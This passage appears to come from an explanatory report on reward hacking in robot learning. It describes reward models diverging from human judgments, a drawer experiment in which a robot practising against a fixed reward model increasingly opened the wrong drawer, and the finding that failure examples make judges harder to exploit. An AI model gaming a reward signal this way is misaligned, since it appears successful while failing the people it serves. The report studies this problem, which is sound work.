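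These problems probably become worse as tasks become harder to judge. Tian and colleagues compared how three reward models and people ranked robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot picked up and placed objects, but on only 52% to 62% when it used tools, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A competent starting policy does not prevent reward hacking. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the robot started with a policy trained by supervised learning, then practised against a fixed reward model. It had to open the middle drawer, but the upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling the upper drawer more than 20 mm further counted as a wrong-object failure. The researchers could count these failures separately because they read the outcomes from the simulator's records, which the reward model did not receive.

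The Playhouse agent's success with people rose along with its reward, so it did not show the extreme form of this problem, in which only reward rises. It probably helped that its reward model had learned from people's marks on agents' mistakes in the same house and that the agent kept copying people while it practised.

The milder form is harder to rule out, because the team did not sort the agent's failures by type. In the drawer experiment, successes and wrong-object failures both rose, so other failures, such as leaving both drawers shut, must have become less common. A success rate counts all failures the same, although a person at home might prefer a robot that does nothing to one that fetches the wrong medicine.

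Examples of failure can make a judge harder to exploit. Tian and colleagues found that showing a vision-language judge videos of real robot failures brought its rankings closer to people's and reduced serious cases of wrongly approved behaviour.
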